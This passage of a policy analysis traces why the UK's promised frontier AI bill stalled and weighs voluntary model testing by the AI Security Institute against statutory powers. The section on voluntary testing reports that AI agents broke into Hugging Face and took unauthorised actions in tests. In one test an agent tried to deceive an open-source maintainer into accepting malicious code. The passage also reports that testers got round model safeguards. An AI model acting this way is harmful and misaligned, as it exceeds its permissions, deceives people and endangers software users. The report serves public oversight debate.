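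The evidence on copyright is circumstantial. Ministers were dealing with the dispute over the Data (Use and Access) Bill in June 2025, and a month later Vallance was talking about an AI bill that would apply across sectors. But Kendall did not give copyright as a reason when Onwurah asked her about the bill that December. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness to the human rights inquiry, which began in July 2025, expected a very narrow bill. The witness had heard rumours that the consultation had slipped into the new year, and said that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", so if copyright did widen the bill, not everyone following it knew.

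By the autumn of 2026, Narayan was using copyright as an argument against having a bill. He told Labour's party conference that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence. He was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Getty Images abandoned the training claim in its case against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Narayan had told MPs in July that the leading companies do not train their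 models in Britain, so his argument does not apply to the models that the bill was about.

On-the-record statements best support the explanation that ministers changed their view. Kendall told the committee that she preferred targeted measures, and Narayan said in July that whether to legislate was "secondary to the outcome". This explanation fits the period after September 2025 well, but not the first year, when Kyle and Vallance were still promising to legislate. Ministers also had not firmly decided against a law. Narayan told Maynard in July that he was "not at all ruling out" putting testing on a statutory footing. In September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

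In his letter, Narayan also confirmed to Byrne that he had not written to his Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, though he had published an article in The Times. We cannot tell from this narrow denial what ministers were discussing privately.

The upheaval of 2026 came too late to explain much of the bill's delay. When Burnham took office, Labour had already been in government for two years and had two King's Speeches. Narayan kept the AI brief, was promoted and began attending Cabinet, so at least one minister knew the history. The reorganisation may have slowed work for some weeks. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, the AI Security Institute's director, that nobody had confirmed its July request for a meeting until that week.

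The bill was probably delayed because Labour promised it before deciding what it should do, and because the ministers who inherited the promise were less convinced they needed a bill. American pressure may have added to their doubts, but the on-record evidence does not establish that it did.

### Whether voluntary testing is enough

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Between 25 and 28 July, the AI Security Institute ran 122 tests of agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and recorded 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. Agents built on Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by deceiving one of its maintainers. The attempt failed,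 and the institute found no real-world harm. It had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards to find out the most they could do, so the results are weak evidence of how the models behave for ordinary customers. But they make it harder to treat testing as purely protective. Any law that requires more tests should also set rules for running them safely, which the government's own testers would have to follow.

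Kyle's bill would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI was already giving the institute access to its models. If Parliament had made the companies' promises to manage serious risks legally binding, the government might have been able to demand an explanation from OpenAI and impose a penalty, depending on how the Act was drafted and how far it could apply to an American company. No such duty existed, and in September Onwurah wrote to Narayan to ask for his view of the incident.

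The incidents also raise a drafting problem that Kyle did not discuss with the committee. As eWeek pointed out, a testing law would have to specify whether it covers only the underlying model or also an agent with access to tools, passwords and the internet. The same model can be much more dangerous with that access.

Narayan had given his fullest defence of voluntary testing to Byrne's committee on 8 July, two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, asked him six questions in a row about the institute and the dangers it was meant to detect. Onwurah's committee questioned Kendall the same day but did not ask about the bill.

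Narayan replied that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had a law giving it access to models before release. Britain was nevertheless the only country outside the United States that could examine closed frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI in advance. He attributed this to the institute's expertise and asked why anyone would replace an arrangement that worked.

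Maynard thought it worked less well than that. He said the institute had been unable to verify how effective GPT-5.5's final configuration was, and had only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was compressed. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail. Both could be right, because a company can hand over a model and still leave too little time to examine it properly. A statutory minimum testing period would address that problem, but a right of access alone would not.

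Outsiders also have difficulty finding out which companies take part. In January 2026, Narayan was asked in a written question whether the institute had received the same early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as it had to Google's Gemini 3. He answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament). When he told Maynard in July that the institute had evaluated all the core recent models, he was referring to three companies, which did not include xAI or Meta.

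Maynard ended by asking whether Britain could stop a dangerous model from being released. "We cannot stop those models," Narayan said, adding that it could not stop capable Chinese models either, many of which anyone can download. He wanted the country to focus on becoming more resilient. Chinese open models limit what a British law could achieve, but the government could still want a say over the American models that British companies and public services use, and it would need legal powers to guarantee it.

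The government continued to rely on the institute after the summer's incidents. In September, when asked about an Anthropic researcher's warning of catastrophe, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. In the remarks quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the spokesperson did not say what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. That matters because the institute regularly finds weaknesses. In February, Onwurah had reminded Narayan that the institute's testers had got round the safeguards of every system covered by its December 2025 report.

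In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, praised the AI Security Institute's technical skill but considered its work disconnected from regulatory action. It called for a dedicated regulator that could compel companies to provide models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

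The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in *Guardrails for growth*, its report of 18 November. It called the institute's work "invaluable" but said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

The BIST Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework. Kyle's bill, as he described it, would have dealt with one of them directly: the lack of statutory powers for access to models. It might have helped with two more, the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims and of evidence that a model is safe before release. He did not offer the committee anything on the other seven:

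- definitions of the harms and levels of risk that society will accept;
- controls on how companies train, contain and use models internally before release;
- mandatory incident reporting;
- a power to restrict or halt deployment;
- stronger safeguards for releases that a company cannot reverse, such as models anyone can download;
- liability and redress for people who suffer harm;
- protection for whistleblowers.

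To fill these gaps, public authorities would need powers to inspect a model, check the developer's evidence and stop a release. The BIST Committee also suggested a general duty on developers to prevent harm, rights for people affected by AI, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It accepted that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction and that no single approach would be enough. This makes its case more convincing than a simple call for the 2024 bill, but also gives ministers much more to draft.

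The government's formal reply is not due until January 2027. The closest it has come to replying so far is Burnham's evidence to the Liaison Committee on 30 November. According to the transcript published by Byrne, he wanted developers to report incidents rapidly and suggested that independent experts might check their work from inside the companies. His principles cover several of the gaps the BIST Committee identified, but he offered them as the start of an international conversation and did not say which would become British law.

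Burnham also said that leading AI companies, including Anthropic, had told him they were worried about how fast things were moving and that "intervention is needed". If so, ministers have less reason to fear that companies would stop cooperating once cooperation became a legal requirement. But a company that welcomes intervention in a private conversation may still oppose a regulator that can block its next product.

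### What the committee's pressure achieved

Onwurah's committee got useful answers on the record, but it did not get a date for the bill, a draft or a consultation. Without its hearings, the public would know much less about what Kyle intended, would not have heard Vallance admit that there was no bill, and might still be expecting a general AI law from Kendall.

Onwurah's most damaging finding was probably Narayan's admission in February that he had seen no overall analysis of the gaps in regulation, because it meant the government had promised to fill gaps without looking for them systematically. She got this answer at another committee, which is a little awkward for her own.

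Other MPs were already asking for a bill. When Iqbal Mohamed called for one in the December 2025 Westminster Hall debate, the minister replied by mentioning, among other things, new AI growth zones in Wales, Oxfordshire and the north-east and better access to computing power for British researchers (Parallel Parliament, *AI safety*, 2025).

The parliamentary committee that called for an AI bill in September 2026 was the Joint Committee on Human Rights. It had held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said of AI that "at present we are unprepared to deal with its consequences". The committee found that regulators have no powers to test AI systems before release or to keep dangerous ones off the market (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

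Its bill would go far beyond Labour's manifesto. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counted 20 formal recommendations. Among them:

- The law would sort AI systems by risk, with heavier duties for the more dangerous ones and codes of practice that the government could update quickly.
- High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them.
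- Everyone in the supply chain, including developers, would have to check for risks to human rights.
- The law would ban some uses, such as inferring people's emotions, and would prohibit very powerful systems that risk widespread, serious harm, including by escaping human control.
- An independent regulator would be able to withdraw systems from the market.

The committee also wanted the bill to give full effect to a Council of Europe convention on AI, which Britain has signed but not ratified. Narayan had told the committee in February that he saw no significant obstacles to this, only a lot of work.

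These proposals would address many harms that a frontier bill would miss, such as an employer's unfair use of software to discipline staff. They are also very close to the all-encompassing law Kendall had already rejected, so ministers can reject them without addressing the handful of companies in the manifesto. The government had two months to respond. Burnham spoke to the Liaison Committee about a fortnight after that deadline, and he did not promise a bill then either.

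The BIST Committee has kept closer to the original pledge and pressed the government harder. It questioned senior officials on 13 October, at its first hearing on the subject. Byrne said afterwards that they had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee). This is Byrne's summary of their evidence, but it is more informative about the government's plans than anything Onwurah's committee had obtained since Kendall's first hearing. Five weeks later the BIST Committee published a report with specific recommendations, something Onwurah's committee never did on frontier AI. Twelve days after that, the BIST Committee's chair questioned the prime minister about it.

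Byrne wrote that his committee's report had "set out many of the principles the PM picked up" in his evidence. The two do overlap, but Burnham attributed his position to conversations with the companies and other leaders, and to the AI Security Institute, whose letter had arrived the day before. He also mentioned that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The committees may have made it easier for him to speak out, but the summer's incidents and the institute's warning probably did more to change his mind.

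Burnham's decision to seek an international agreement first has also changed what the MPs are examining. Alongside its report, the BIST Committee called for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027.
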